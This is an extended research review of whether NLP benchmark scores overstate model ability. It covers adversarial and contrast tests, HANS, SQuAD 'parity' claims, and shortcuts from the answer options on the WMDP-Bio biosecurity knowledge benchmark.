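The consistency figures are lower than the accuracies partly because a system has to get every version of a question right. ROPES has one edited version for each original. If errors on the two were unrelated, a system with these accuracies would get both right in 0.477 × 0.325, or 15.5 percent, of pairs, and the reported figure is 17.6 percent. The reported figures for three other datasets made up of pairs (IMDb, PERSPECTRUM and MC-TACO) are also within three points of the figures calculated this way, so consistency adds little to the two accuracies for these datasets. Gardner and colleagues gave no consistency figure for people, but someone who gets 76 percent of the ROPES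 originals and 73 percent of the edited versions right must get both right in at least 49 percent of pairs, which is still far above the system's 17.6 percent.

Consistency is informative for the grammar system, which had to decide which word a phrase belongs to. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the last four words belong to "talks", but if the ending is changed to "with great urgency", the phrase belongs to "demanded". If the system's errors on the two versions had been unrelated, its consistency would have been about 30 percent (0.647 × 0.460), but it was only 17.3 percent. In most pairs, it seems to have attached the phrase to the same word both times, whatever the phrase said. The same kind of system scored 95.7 percent on a standard test of sentence structure, where such cases are a small part of the total.

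Contrast sets are fairly quick to write. Most edits took one to three minutes, so an expert could produce roughly 1,000 items in about a week, although grammatical edits took 10 to 15 minutes each. As Gardner and colleagues acknowledge, contrast sets can expose a shortcut but cannot rule one out, because nobody can write every possible variation of an item.

Crowdworkers can make similar edits, which researchers can use for training as well as testing. For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019), Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton paid crowdworkers 65 cents an edit to reverse the verdict of film reviews without making unnecessary changes. One worker changed "worst" to "wildest" and three stars to eight. A simple word-counting classifier trained on 1,707 original reviews got 80.0 percent of the original test reviews right but only 51.0 percent of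 the edited ones, about the same as guessing. It had learned, among other things, that "romantic" suggests a good review and "horror" a bad one, and the workers had left those words unchanged. After training on both versions, it scored 83.7 percent on the originals and 87.3 percent on the edited reviews. BERT depended less on such words. Trained only on the originals, it scored 87.4 percent on the original test reviews and 82.2 percent on the edited ones.

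BERT had more trouble with SNLI, the inference dataset built from photo captions. Trained on all of SNLI, it scored 90.4 percent on the original pairs and 54.3 percent on pairs whose premises workers had rewritten to change the label. A baseline that saw only the hypothesis fell from 69.0 to 15.4 percent, far below chance, because its predictions do not change with the premise.

Scores depend on who edits the text. With more training data, BERT scored 88.3 percent on the reviews crowdworkers had edited. In a similar setup, it scored 84.2 percent when Gardner and colleagues had experts edit the same reviews. Crowdworkers may repeat themselves when they edit, just as they did when they wrote SNLI. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) points out that workers who rely on simple patterns may change only a few of the features that determine the label.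 The edited items would then test only those features.

### One suspected rule

Edits like these show that a system depends on something it shouldn't, but often don't show what it is. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) started from the guess that inference systems treat a premise as entailing any hypothesis made up of the same words. This shortcut usually gives the right answer. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge". But it doesn't entail "The actor was paid by the judge", which has the same words as the premise but reverses who paid whom.

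They suspected this rule because it usually worked on the training data of MultiNLI. Among items whose hypothesis used only words from the premise, the rule gave the right answer for 2,158 and the wrong one for 261. A system trained on these data would lose very little accuracy by adopting it.

Their test, HANS, has 30,000 items covering this rule and two narrower versions of it. The first is that a premise entails any unbroken run of its words. This fails for "The senator near the lawyer danced", which does not entail "The lawyer danced". The second is that a premise entails any complete clause within it. This fails for "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist", which does not entail "The actor slept". Each of the three rules gives the right answer on half of its items and the wrong answer on the other half. A program generated the items from 30 sentence patterns, using nouns and verbs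 that stay plausible together when the nouns are swapped, so knowing what judges and actors usually do doesn't help.

McCoy and colleagues trained four systems on MultiNLI and tested them on HANS. The systems only had to say whether the premise entailed the hypothesis, so guessing would give 50 percent. In the last three columns, the first figure is the percentage correct where the rule gives the right answer, and the second is the percentage correct where it gives the wrong one:

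| System | MultiNLI test | Shared words | Run of words | Clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 72 | 99 / 1 | 100 / 2 | 97 / 3 |
| ESIM | 77 | 98 / 1 | 100 / 2 | 99 / 1 |
| SPINN | 67 | 96 / 2 | 96 / 6 | 93 / 11 |
| BERT | 84 | 95 / 16 | 99 / 4 | 98 / 16 |

The figures for the separate groups show that BERT answered "entailment" almost every time, so its average of about 55 percent over all six groups is not the result of guessing. McCoy and colleagues also tested crowdworkers on a sample of the items, discarding the 105 of 200 who failed simple control questions. The rest averaged 76 percent, which is lower than BERT's score on MultiNLI, but they did about equally well where the rule was right (75 percent) and where it was wrong (77 percent). Three linguists scored 97 percent. So the items are hard for people in a hurry, but people do not make the errors that the rule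 predicts.

BERT did not always follow the rule. It correctly answered half of the items in which the clause followed a word such as "if" or "unless", but none of the items in which the subject and object had swapped places, as in "The doctors visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctors".

BERT may have been able to tell subject from object despite these failures. McCoy and colleagues cite earlier work in which BERT did well at matching verbs to their subjects, and they think nothing in MultiNLI required it to use this information. To test this, they added 30,000 new items built on the HANS patterns to the training data, an increase of about 8 percent. BERT then scored about 100 percent on every part of HANS, and its MultiNLI score did not fall.

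As with BiDAF, some of this improvement was narrow. BERT handled some patterns well even when they were left out of the extra training. But it scored 0 percent on another omitted pattern, passive sentences that entail the hypothesis, which it had always got right before. None of the passive sentences in the extra training entailed the hypothesis, so BERT had probably replaced one rule with another.

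### How the methods differ

| | Who picks the change | How natural the items are | Built against a particular model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AddSent | A program, with corrections by crowdworkers | Real paragraph plus a readable but irrelevant sentence | Yes, in choosing among the versions; AddOneSent, no |
| AddAny | A search program | Real paragraph plus gibberish | Yes, at every step |
| Contrast sets | Experts, usually the dataset's creators | Close to the original items | No |
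| Counterfactual edits | Crowdworkers | Close to the original items | No |
| HANS | Researchers with a guess about a rule | Grammatical but repetitive and artificial | No, but aimed at a rule that models probably use |

Contrast sets seem the best guide to whether an ordinary test score is inflated, because their items stay close to the ones that produced the score. Gardner and colleagues kept models out of the editing because, they argue, an editor who watches a model's answers will drift toward that model's particular weaknesses. Known flaws in the existing datasets they were adding to may still have influenced them, and they recommend making contrast sets before a dataset is released.

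HANS is better for finding out why a system fails, because each item separates one rule from correct reasoning, but it cannot show how much the rule matters in ordinary use. The 261 counterexamples in MultiNLI make up less than 0.1% of its 392,702 training items, so a system can get nearly all such cases wrong and still score high.

AddSent is somewhere in between. Its paragraphs are real, but a sentence about Jeff Dean and the Champ Bowl would not appear in an encyclopedia article, and the systems were trained on paragraphs without such sentences. Some of the drop in accuracy may therefore be due to unfamiliar material. But people had no special preparation either, and they were hardly affected.

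### Do such tests understate what a system can do?

Bowman (2021) argues in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* that absolute scores on test sets collected to defeat a model are "meaningless as measures of model capabilities". Suppose a system gets 90 percent of a test right, and researchers keep only the items it got wrong. Its score on those items is zero, and the same method would give a zero to any system that ever makes a mistake. Similar systems will also do badly on those items, however capable they are. Bowman points out that even a careful person could score zero, because the official label is often just the majority view on a question where reasonable people disagree.

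Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, add that such a test rewards systems for being different without being better. A second system that also gets 90 percent right but makes other mistakes will do well, since the test doesn't include its mistakes. The selection also removes whatever the first system has mastered, even if it is an essential part of the task. Tedeschi and colleagues also worry that adding many such items may give too much weight to rare events.

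Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured some of these effects with 18 models and four datasets. They used each model as a filter, removing the test items that simple classifiers could answer from that model's internal representation of the text, and then scored all the models on the remaining items. Except for the weakest, which had no room to fall, nearly every model ranked lower when it was the filter, typically by several places. The order of the other models also changed depending on the filter. Stronger filters left a larger share of items whose labels the original crowdworkers had disagreed about.

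But the filtered items were also hard for models other than the one used as the filter. On MultiNLI, most models scored between 80 and 90 percent before filtering, and none scored above 45 percent with the strongest filter. Phang and colleagues found the same pattern in Adversarial NLI, a dataset for which crowdworkers wrote items to fool particular models. In its later rounds, most models did no better than chance, and RoBERTa, the model the workers had been trying to fool, did clearly worse than chance. Targeting a model makes a test unfair to that model, but much of the test's difficulty is shared by other models.

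The objection is strongest against AddAny, as BiDAF scored 2.7 and Match-LSTM 48.8 on the same items. AddSent's figure of 36.4 is also a worst case, because it uses the most damaging sentence for each system. But Jia and Liang altered a random sample of questions, whether or not the systems had got them wrong, so a system that ignored the irrelevant sentence would have kept its original score. AddOneSent doesn't select sentences for their effect on any system, and the average was still only 46.6.

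The objection barely applies to contrast sets, which Bowman and Dahl themselves list among the promising ways to repair a benchmark. HANS does select cases where a rule fails, but it includes an equal number where the rule works. BERT's 4 percent score on the cases where the rule fails would by itself be a poor estimate of how well it understands sentences, but combined with its 99 percent score on the others, it is strong evidence of how BERT was choosing its answers.

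Bowman also objects that researchers kept citing Jia and Liang's paper as evidence about current systems, although by 2019 newer systems made far fewer of these errors. He proposes that anyone reporting a failure state what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best available, and whether the test was set up to trick it or a model like it.

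## Was parity really due to shortcuts, and did better models remove the problem?

The claim that shortcuts produced the parity scores of January 2018 is based mostly on experiments with other systems. Jia and Liang published their distracting sentences in 2017, before Microsoft's and Alibaba's systems reached the leaderboard. The hypothesis-only baselines and HANS concern inference, a different task. Some evidence concerns the January systems, but it supports a weaker claim.

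### A parity system on altered paragraphs

Alibaba's researchers described their system in *Multi-Granularity Hierarchical Attention Fusion Networks for Reading Comprehension and Question Answering* (Wang, Yan and Wu, 2018) and tested it on Jia and Liang's altered paragraphs. The version that Alibaba had announced was an ensemble, which combines the answers of 15 separately trained copies of the model. Its F1 was 88.4 on SQuAD's public development questions, 64.2 with one irrelevant sentence added at random (AddOneSent), and 54.8 with the most damaging of several sentences added (AddSent). The random sentence lowered the system's F1 by 24 points, compared with 3.4 for the crowdworkers in Jia and Liang's experiment.

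Wang and colleagues called their method "very powerful and robust" because every other system they listed had done worse. They did not list Microsoft's system, so the evidence about it is indirect.

The best indirect evidence comes from Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*. They took over 100 systems from the SQuAD leaderboard, exactly as the developers had submitted them, and ran them on four new tests. To make the tests, they repeated SQuAD's original procedure almost step for step and changed only the source of the text. One test used other Wikipedia articles, and the rest used New York Times articles, Reddit posts and Amazon product reviews. Neither January system was among those they ran, but one ensemble, the Reinforced Mnemonic Reader, had a SQuAD score almost identical to theirs. These are some of the F1 scores:

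| | SQuAD | New Wikipedia test | New York Times | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforced Mnemonic Reader, ensemble | 88.5 | 86.5 | 84.1 | 74.2 |
| BERT-Large | 92.7 | 90.8 | 90.6 | 81.2 |
| XLNet-123 | 94.9 | 92.2 | 92.8 | 84.9 |
| Delphi, trained on six datasets | 94.7 | 92.2 | 93.4 | 88.0 |
| The researchers themselves | 95.1 | 92.4 | 95.0 | 92.2 |

On the new Wikipedia questions, the systems lost only about 1.5 points on average, so years of competition on one test had not made the scores meaningless. On Reddit and Amazon they lost 14.0 and 17.4 points, while the researchers lost about 3. Miller and colleagues found that differences in answer types, sentence complexity and reasoning difficulty explained only a small part of the drop. An F1 of 88 in 2018 therefore reflected a real, repeatable skill at answering crowdworkers' questions about Wikipedia, but much of that skill did not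 carry over to informal writing.

### Three possible causes

Giveaway clues in the items, the main problem with SNLI, explain little of SQuAD's scores, because QANet did very badly when Kaushik and Lipton hid the question or the passage. QANet's design led the leaderboard when they published. *QANet* (2018) also reports a test on paragraphs with an irrelevant sentence added, using the same system that had scored 84.6 on the ordinary test. Wang and colleagues list its score on this altered test, AddOneSent, as 55.7, nearly 29 points lower. QANet needed both the question and the passage, but the way it connected them was easy to disrupt.

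The narrowness of the task explains more of the parity. Every question had its answer in the paragraph, often near similar words, so a system could do well largely by matching words. An added sentence misleads such a system by offering a second match. Wang and colleagues found that removing the component that matches the question to the passage cut the F1 of a single copy of their system from 87.0 to 72.0. They suggested that similarity between question and passage is strong evidence of where the answer is. But removing a major component would harm most systems, so the drop is only weak evidence that the system relied on word matching.

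On AddOneSent, Alibaba's system lost 24 of its 88 points, so about a quarter of its score depended on the paragraph containing nothing else that resembled the question. This is only a rough estimate of the share of answers it found by matching. The true share could be larger, because one added sentence will not mislead a system every time, or smaller, because the system had never seen such sentences in training.

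The weak human baseline doesn't explain how systems scored 88 points, but it does explain why people called that score parity. In SQuAD's first release, Rajpurkar and colleagues reported a human F1 of 86.8, which both January systems would have beaten. The official figure in 2018 was 91.2. Miller and colleagues obtained 95.1 by answering about 1,000 of the questions themselves, after practicing on 500 others and comparing their answers with the official ones. This seems the fairest of the three figures, since the systems had also learned from examples what kind of answer was expected. Alibaba's system was 6.5 points below it. A Microsoft system first passed the official figure in September 2018, and XLNet matched the 95.1 in 2019, so a better human baseline would have delayed parity on F1 by less than a year.

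It is fair to say that the systems had learned a limited skill, a substantial part of which was matching words, and that this skill scored almost as well on SQuAD as reading would have. Saying that the January scores came from shortcuts is therefore too strong.

### "Superhuman" scores on other tests

Other tests besides SQuAD also had weak human baselines. Declerck and colleagues examined SuperGLUE, a collection of ten language tests. By 2023, people had fallen to eighth place on its leaderboard. On almost all the tests, people had answered only a sample of the questions the systems answered. For one set of yes-or-no questions, the sample was 100 items, or 3 percent of the test. Pay ranged from $3.60 to $23.75 an hour where the organizers disclosed it.

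Errors in the answer key can also favor the systems. In MultiRC, one of the ten tests, readers decide which of several proposed answers to a question are correct. One item asks what causes changes in the motion of a moving object. The key marks "Mass of the object" as true and "The object's mass" as false. A careful person will mark both the same way and so get one wrong. A system may get both right if it has learned an accidental pattern in the training data that predicts the key. People scored 81.8 on MultiRC and the best system scored 89.6, and some of that lead may come from such patterns.

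Declerck and colleagues concluded that there was no real evidence of superhuman language ability. They added that, without fairer experiments, nobody could claim people were still better either.

### Later systems on the same tests

Researchers kept using the altered tests as models improved. In 2023, Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023), in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, took 19 models with between 60 million and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and trained them further on standard datasets. For each altered test, they reported the best score among models that had reached at least 85 on the ordinary test. The table compares these results with earlier ones, some of which Bowman had collected. All figures are F1, rounded:

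| | Year | SQuAD | AddSent | AddOneSent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet, ensemble | 2017 | 81 | 39 | 50 |
| Alibaba's SLQA+, ensemble | 2018 | 88 | 55 | 64 |
| BERT-Base | 2018 | 87 | 64 | 72 |
| XLNet-Base | 2019 | 89 | 69 | 77 |
| Best model in Gupta and colleagues | 2023 | 94 | 84 | 85 |
| Crowdworkers | 2017 | 93 | 80 | 89 |

BERT-Base scored slightly lower than Alibaba's system on ordinary questions but eight or nine points higher on altered ones, an improvement the leaderboard did not show. By 2019 the error rate on AddSent was about half what it had been in 2017. By 2023 the best model lost 9 points on AddOneSent, where people lost 3, so the weakness was much smaller but had not quite disappeared.

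The 2023 model's apparent lead over people on AddSent is less reliable. AddSent should be clearly harder than AddOneSent because it keeps the most damaging sentence, and every earlier system's scores on the two tests differ by at least eight points. The 2023 model's scores differ by one point, which suggests that Gupta and colleagues may have averaged over the sentences.

For inference and contrast sets, the evidence is more mixed. The earlier HANS scores here average BERT's results on items where the suspected rule gives the right answer and items where it gives the wrong one, so guessing would score 50. "Hard" items are those that a hypothesis-only classifier got wrong.

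| Test | Earlier system | Best model in 2023 | Same model, ordinary test |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, hard items | 72.7 (DIIN, 2018) | 85.5 | 92.1 |
| MultiNLI, hard items, matched | 64.1 (DIIN, 2018) | 88.4 | 91.4 |
| HANS, shared words | 56 (BERT, 2019) | 98.9 | 92.1 |
| HANS, run of words | 52 (BERT, 2019) | 70.3 | 92.2 |
| HANS, clause | 57 (BERT, 2019) | 71.2 | 92.3 |
| IMDb, edited reviews | 84.2 (BERT, 2020) | 95.7 | 96.0 |
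| BoolQ contrast set | 71.1 (RoBERTa, 2020) | 79.3 | 89.2 |

Gupta and colleagues also give 98.9 as the best score on HANS as a whole. This must be a mistake, because the three parts are the same size and their best scores average only 80.

The problem had practically disappeared on film reviews and nearly disappeared on MultiNLI's hard items. But models that scored 92 percent on ordinary inference items still got about 30 percent of the items in two parts of HANS wrong. Size alone did not fix this. *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* (2023) cites an earlier finding that RoBERTa and the much larger GPT-3 did about equally well on HANS after training on MultiNLI. Better training data seems to have helped more. Gupta and colleagues trained an 11-billion-parameter model on WANLI, a more carefully made inference dataset, and it did not break down on any part of HANS. This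 fits McCoy and colleagues' suspicion that BERT failed because nothing in MultiNLI required it to do better.

Contrast consistency, which counts only the sets where a model gets every item right, improved least. Gupta and colleagues tested Flan-T5, which had been trained on examples from all the original datasets except one added later. Consistency was much higher than in 2020 on four datasets, including IMDb and ROPES, but on BoolQ and DROP it did not improve as much as the ordinary scores. It was high only on IMDb. Having the model reason step by step before answering did not raise consistency on any dataset.

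Early chatbots were uneven too. In *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (2023), gpt-3.5-turbo had an F1 of about 80 on SQuAD when given a few examples. It lost between 1 and 28 points, depending on how the researchers altered the items.

GPT-4 did better, but against a harder kind of distraction. *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2024) used questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, and added fake paragraphs that lead to a wrong answer by a similar chain of reasoning. On 250 questions, GPT-4's F1 fell from 87.1 to 79.9 with two fake paragraphs and from 91.1 to 77.0 with four. These paragraphs are far subtler than a sentence about Jeff Dean and the Champ Bowl, and people might lose points on them too.

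The leading models of late 2026 are much stronger than any of these, and the original distracting sentences probably no longer mislead them. But a high score on the old sets would now prove less than it would have in 2018, because the items have been public for years and models may have seen them in training.

### Bowman's charge of underclaiming

Bowman's objection to the way researchers cited Jia and Liang was part of his wider argument that researchers had begun to correct hype by making the opposite mistake, which he called underclaiming. He quotes a 2020 article that cites Jia and Liang's paper for the claim that "current deep learning systems" behave unpredictably on unfamiliar data, although that paper studied systems from before BERT. He also randomly sampled ten papers analyzing language models from a 2021 conference. None studied a model released after summer 2019, and five studied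 only BERT. The choice of model can make a large difference. On one commonsense test, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while the newer DeBERTa scored 96 percent.

Bowman accepts that careful analysis takes time, but he argues that anyone who reads the literature will compare the successes of the newest models with the failures of older ones. This mistake tends to persist because developers try to reproduce earlier successes in each new model and have no reason to reproduce the failures.

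He gives two reasons why this is dangerous. First, if critics play down what a system can do in the hope of discouraging its use, a company that sees the system working will stop believing them, including when they warn that it is biased or harmful. Second, if AI becomes powerful enough to be catastrophic, a field that underestimates its own progress will be poorly prepared.

Declerck and colleagues' 2023 paper partly illustrates the complaint. Their case against superhuman claims relies partly on experiments with BERT from 2019. They also cite Kaushik and Lipton as finding that leading question-answering systems used stored knowledge "without performing any 'reading'", but Kaushik and Lipton's result on SQuAD was nearly the opposite.

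In the most useful reply, Gupta and colleagues agree that researchers have relied on old models for too long, and their re-test supports Bowman in several places. They found 14 pairs of training and test data on which a model with over 90 percent accuracy lost no more than 3 points. Earlier papers had used all 14 to study unfamiliar text. They also found that studies of another kind of attack, which makes small changes to the wording, had exaggerated its success. But they reject the idea that the old problems are over, and ask, "If we cared about these challenges before, why should we stop now?"

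Part of their evidence comes from sets of simple items, with each set testing one basic skill, such as handling negation or synonyms. They gave 53 of these sets to models trained to recognize duplicate questions. All the models scored above 89 percent on the ordinary test, but on seven of the sets, no model scored above 60 percent. Larger models usually did better, but the gains leveled off.

So Bowman was right that the AddSent failures people kept citing were shrinking fast, but other weaknesses persisted in later models, as his critics said. Only testing a current model can show whether a given weakness remains.

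### Artifacts in newer work

Researchers still report artifacts and distraction, often with small or old models. *Power in Numbers* (2024) found that one added sentence cut ELECTRA-Small's performance on SQuAD in half. ELECTRA-Small has about 14 million parameters, roughly a thousandth as many as the largest model Gupta and colleagues tested. *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (2025) used HANS to study Llama-2, a model from 2023.

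Mathew (2026), in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, again trained ELECTRA-Small on SNLI hypotheses without the premises. The paper reports 57.7 percent accuracy in the text but 45.8 percent in the results table. Both figures are above the 33 percent expected from guessing and below the 67.0 percent that a simple word-based classifier reached in 2018. The experiment is therefore poor evidence of how strong the artifacts are, although the artifacts are still there because SNLI's sentences have not changed.

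Artifacts stay in a dataset when models improve, though a better model may rely on them less or find new ones. Writing the items with a language model can make the artifacts worse, as Proebsting and Poliak found with SNLI. Each new test therefore needs its own checks for artifacts, even if current models do well on older tests.

### The scores came first, and much of the ability followed

There is strong evidence that scores overstated ability in 2018. Some of it comes from a direct test of one of the two parity systems by its own developers, who had reason to want a good result. More comes from the Reddit and Amazon tests, which contain no tricks and on which people did almost as well as on Wikipedia.

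The evidence that models' reading ability later caught up with their scores is good for some weaknesses and thin for others. The most convincing evidence also comes from Miller and colleagues, because developers could not have prepared for tests that did not yet exist. Across the systems they tested, each additional point on SQuAD went with about 1.2 more points on Reddit, 1.4 on Amazon and 1.5 on AddSent, so the gaps narrowed as SQuAD scores rose. The 2023 figures somewhat overstate how well any single model did, since they show the best of many models on each test separately. Even by those figures, most of the problem remains for contrast sets.

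In 2018, Alibaba's system and BERT-Base had nearly the same leaderboard score, but one of them was considerably better at ignoring an irrelevant sentence. The leaderboard therefore could not show when systems gained this ability.

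## Can bioweapons knowledge tests be passed by shortcuts?

Many of the tests developers use to judge a model's knowledge of dangerous biology are multiple-choice. Test writers have to invent wrong answers as well as right ones, much as SNLI's crowdworkers had to invent false sentences as well as true ones. The options could therefore similarly give the answer away.

One of the most common of these tests is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes its 4,157 four-option questions about biology, computer security and chemistry, which cost over $200,000 to develop. Academics and consultants wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organizations checked each one. A public list of dangerous facts would help attackers, so the writers asked about knowledge that leads up to such facts, is closely related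 to them or forms one part of them. The biology part, WMDP-Bio, has 1,273 questions on subjects such as the history of biological weapons and laboratory methods for studying viruses.

Li and colleagues wrote that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help an attacker, but a model with a high score is not necessarily unsafe, because it may be unable to combine the facts into the steps needed to make a weapon. This interpretation still assumes that a model with a high score has the knowledge the test is meant to measure.

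### With the questions hidden

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) in effect repeated the hypothesis-only test on WMDP-Bio by showing three language models the four options of each item without the question. Llama 3.3 70B chose the right option 54.67 percent of the time, Llama 4 Scout 51.38 percent and OLMo 2 32B 50.12 percent. These scores are about twice the 25 percent expected from guessing. The hypothesis-only classifier also did about twice as well as chance on SNLI.

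Llama 3.3 scored highest, and it probably did not see the questions during training, because its training data reportedly ends in December 2023, three months before WMDP appeared. The other models might have seen them.

All three models got the same 405 items right, which is 31.8 percent of the test. Three models guessing at random would all be right on about one item in 64, or 20 items. If the models had reached their actual scores independently, all three would have been right on about 179 items (0.5467 × 0.5138 × 0.5012 × 1,273). They must have been responding to many of the same features.

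One such feature is length. Always choosing the longest option gives the right answer 46 percent of the time, probably because a correct answer needs details and qualifications that a wrong one doesn't.

Other giveaways are harder to classify. One of the 405 items asks what a certain enzyme does in influenza viruses. The right option, that it copies the virus's genetic material, is also the longest, so a model could choose it by length or by using some textbook biology. In another item, about viruses that infect bacteria, the longest option is wrong. But two of the four options explain why genes that seem useless in a laboratory may be needed elsewhere, so a model could infer roughly what the question was from those options.

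### Two repaired versions

O'Brien and colleagues made two versions of WMDP-Bio that should be harder to pass this way. For the first, they removed the 405 items that all three models had guessed correctly, leaving a "robust" subset of 868.

The second version, called a cloze test, keeps the questions but does not list the options, so the model cannot compare them. The researchers run the model once for each of the four possible answers and record the probability the model assigns to that answer as a continuation of the question, adjusted for length. The most probable answer counts as the model's choice. This method cannot work for questions with answers such as "Both A and C", so the researchers excluded 197 items and kept 1,076.

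They used both versions in an experiment on training data. They wanted to know whether a model stays ignorant of dangerous biology if its developers remove the subject from the text it learns from. They trained one model with 6.9 billion parameters on unfiltered text and others on filtered text. The strong filter dropped every document containing at least two terms from a list of 6,178 specialist terms, or about 8 percent of the documents in the main stage of training. The weak filter was the same in the main stage, but in the final stage it kept documents that a classifier judged harmless. The table also includes three models from other developers:

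| Percent correct | All 1,273 items | 405 shortcut items | 868 robust items | Options not listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered model | 52.79 | 73.33 | 43.20 | 36.34 |
| Weak filter | 41.16 | 56.79 | 33.87 | about 25 |
| Strong filter | 39.91 | 49.14 | 34.68 | about 25 |
| Gemma-3 4B | 61.04 | 79.51 | 52.42 | 36.15 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 67.32 | 86.67 | 58.29 | 42.94 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.43 | 89.14 | 64.63 | 46.28 |

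The unfiltered model's overall score is an average of its scores on the two groups of items, weighted by their size:

0.318 × 73.33 + 0.682 × 43.20 = 23.3 + 29.5 = 52.8

The same calculation gives the reported overall score in every other row except the strong filter's, where it gives 39.3 instead of 39.91.

A developer who reported only the 52.79 would make the model look more knowledgeable than its 43.20 on the robust items suggests. The robust score is also an imperfect measure of knowledge. One can calculate from the three guessing models' overall scores that they got between 27 and 34 percent of the robust items right without the questions. That is close to chance, but partly because the researchers had removed the items those models could guess. As with HellaSwag, other models may find clues that these missed.

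### Do the shortcut items still measure knowledge?

The unfiltered model used some knowledge of biology to answer the 405 items. Strong filtering of biology from the training data cut the score on these items by 24 points, from 73.33 to 49.14. The score would hardly have changed if the unfiltered model had relied only on clues such as length. On the robust items, strong filtering cut the score by only about 9 points.

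The drop on the shortcut items was larger partly because the unfiltered model started further above chance on them. Guessing gives 25 percent, and the model scored 48.3 points above that on the shortcut items and 18.2 points above it on the robust ones. Strong filtering removed about half of this margin in both groups (50 and 47 percent). By this measure, the shortcut items depend on biology about as much as the robust ones do.

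To check whether the filtered models had just had less practice with multiple-choice questions, O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one further on almost 99,000 multiple-choice documents. Both gained about two points on the robust items, so the gap between them stayed about the same. Filtering had also left the models' scores on unrelated subjects largely unchanged.

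But another of their experiments suggests that WMDP-Bio measures more than knowledge of true facts. They had a language model rewrite biology papers to contain false information, and mixed these versions into the training data of filtered models. They expected lower scores, but the scores often rose. They suspect that even false papers made the models familiar enough with the language of biology to exploit the clues in the answer options.

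So the 405 items seem to reward knowledge, familiarity with how biologists write, and clues such as length, and we can't tell from a score how much each contributed. The items may also be easier overall, since three models could answer them with half the information missing. Difficulty therefore probably explains part of the 30-point gap between the two groups, as it did with the "easy" and "hard" items of SNLI.

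### How models answer from the options alone

Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) studied the same behavior on general tests in *Artifacts or Abduction*. They gave four open models only the answer options from three popular benchmarks. In 11 of the 12 pairings of model and benchmark, the model did significantly better than a program that always picks the most common answer letter.

They then tried to find out why. To test for memorized answers, they gave the models the question but replaced all four options with the correct answer, so that only a model that remembered the right letter could succeed. The models did about as well as chance. Next they showed the models one option at a time and asked whether it was true. In several cases, judging the options separately did not fully explain the scores, so the models were probably comparing them with one another. Finally, they asked the models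 to guess the missing question and then answer it. In 43 cases, Llama 2 guessed a question that one of the options answered and then chose the right answer. Its question matched the original in meaning in 42 percent of these cases. Balepur and colleagues found in 2025 that reasoning models had become much better at this.

Like other partial-input baselines, these experiments do not show what a model does when it has the question. *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?* (Balepur and Rudinger, 2024) tested twelve models on a contrast set of 820 commonsense questions and found that they did not depend on clues in the options when they also had the question. The evidence is less reassuring for graduate-level questions. When GPT-5 Mini and two other models answered without reasoning in the 2025 experiments by Balepur and colleagues, they scored only slightly higher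 with the question than without it. The gap widened when the models reasoned first, so reasoning probably makes these scores more trustworthy.

A model can find many more clues if researchers train it to look for them. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model on the answer options of several benchmarks and tested it on options it hadn't seen. One benchmark was GoldenSwag, a corrected version of HellaSwag whose makers had removed items that models could answer without the description. From the options alone, the trained model got 93 percent of GoldenSwag right, compared with 87 percent of HellaSwag. The robust subset of WMDP-Bio may have the same problem, since its makers also used untrained models to decide which items to remove.

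Adding more answer options does not prevent shortcuts if a language model writes the options. MMLU-Pro has ten options per question, most of them added by GPT-4 Turbo. The trained model scored 41 percent on it without seeing the questions, when chance is 10 percent. It scored 39 percent on the original MMLU, which has four options.

### Asking for an answer in the model's own words

Someone who wants help with a biological weapon will not give the model four options to choose from. Chandak and colleagues therefore recommend showing the model only the question and having a second model check whether its answer matches the official one. They compared this method with several others on hard mathematics problems, where a program can reliably check free answers. They measured how well each method agreed with the program using a statistic called Scott's π:

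π = (A − E) / (1 − E)

A is the share of answers on which the two gradings agree, and E is the share on which they would agree by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0.

| Method | Agreement (π) with the checked free answers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Judging each option separately as true or false | 0.43 |
| Cloze | 0.07 |
| Free answer, checked by a small model against the official answer | 0.97 |

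Most of the errors with ordinary multiple choice came from giving credit for problems that the model could not solve on its own. Cloze scores had almost no relation to whether a model could produce the answer. Models score much lower on WMDP-Bio in the cloze format, where the options are not listed, but those low scores are therefore poor evidence that a model lacks the knowledge.

A test can get a model's average right while being wrong about which problems the model can solve. Judging options separately gave an average of 50 percent, close to the 52 percent for free answers. But with averages near 50 percent, a π of 0.43 means that the two methods disagreed on more than a quarter of the problems.

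Free-form answers have drawbacks too. Chandak and colleagues had to discard more than half of the questions they took from existing tests, because those questions made sense only with the answer options or had several good answers. They did not test whether a model could fool the checker with vague answers.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

The biosecurity organization SecureBio designed its Virology Capabilities Test, or VCT, to avoid several of these faults. The questions are about how to carry out a laboratory procedure with viruses or why one has failed, and many include images. They draw on practical knowledge that specialists seldom write down, and the test's writers tried to make sure nobody could find the answers online.

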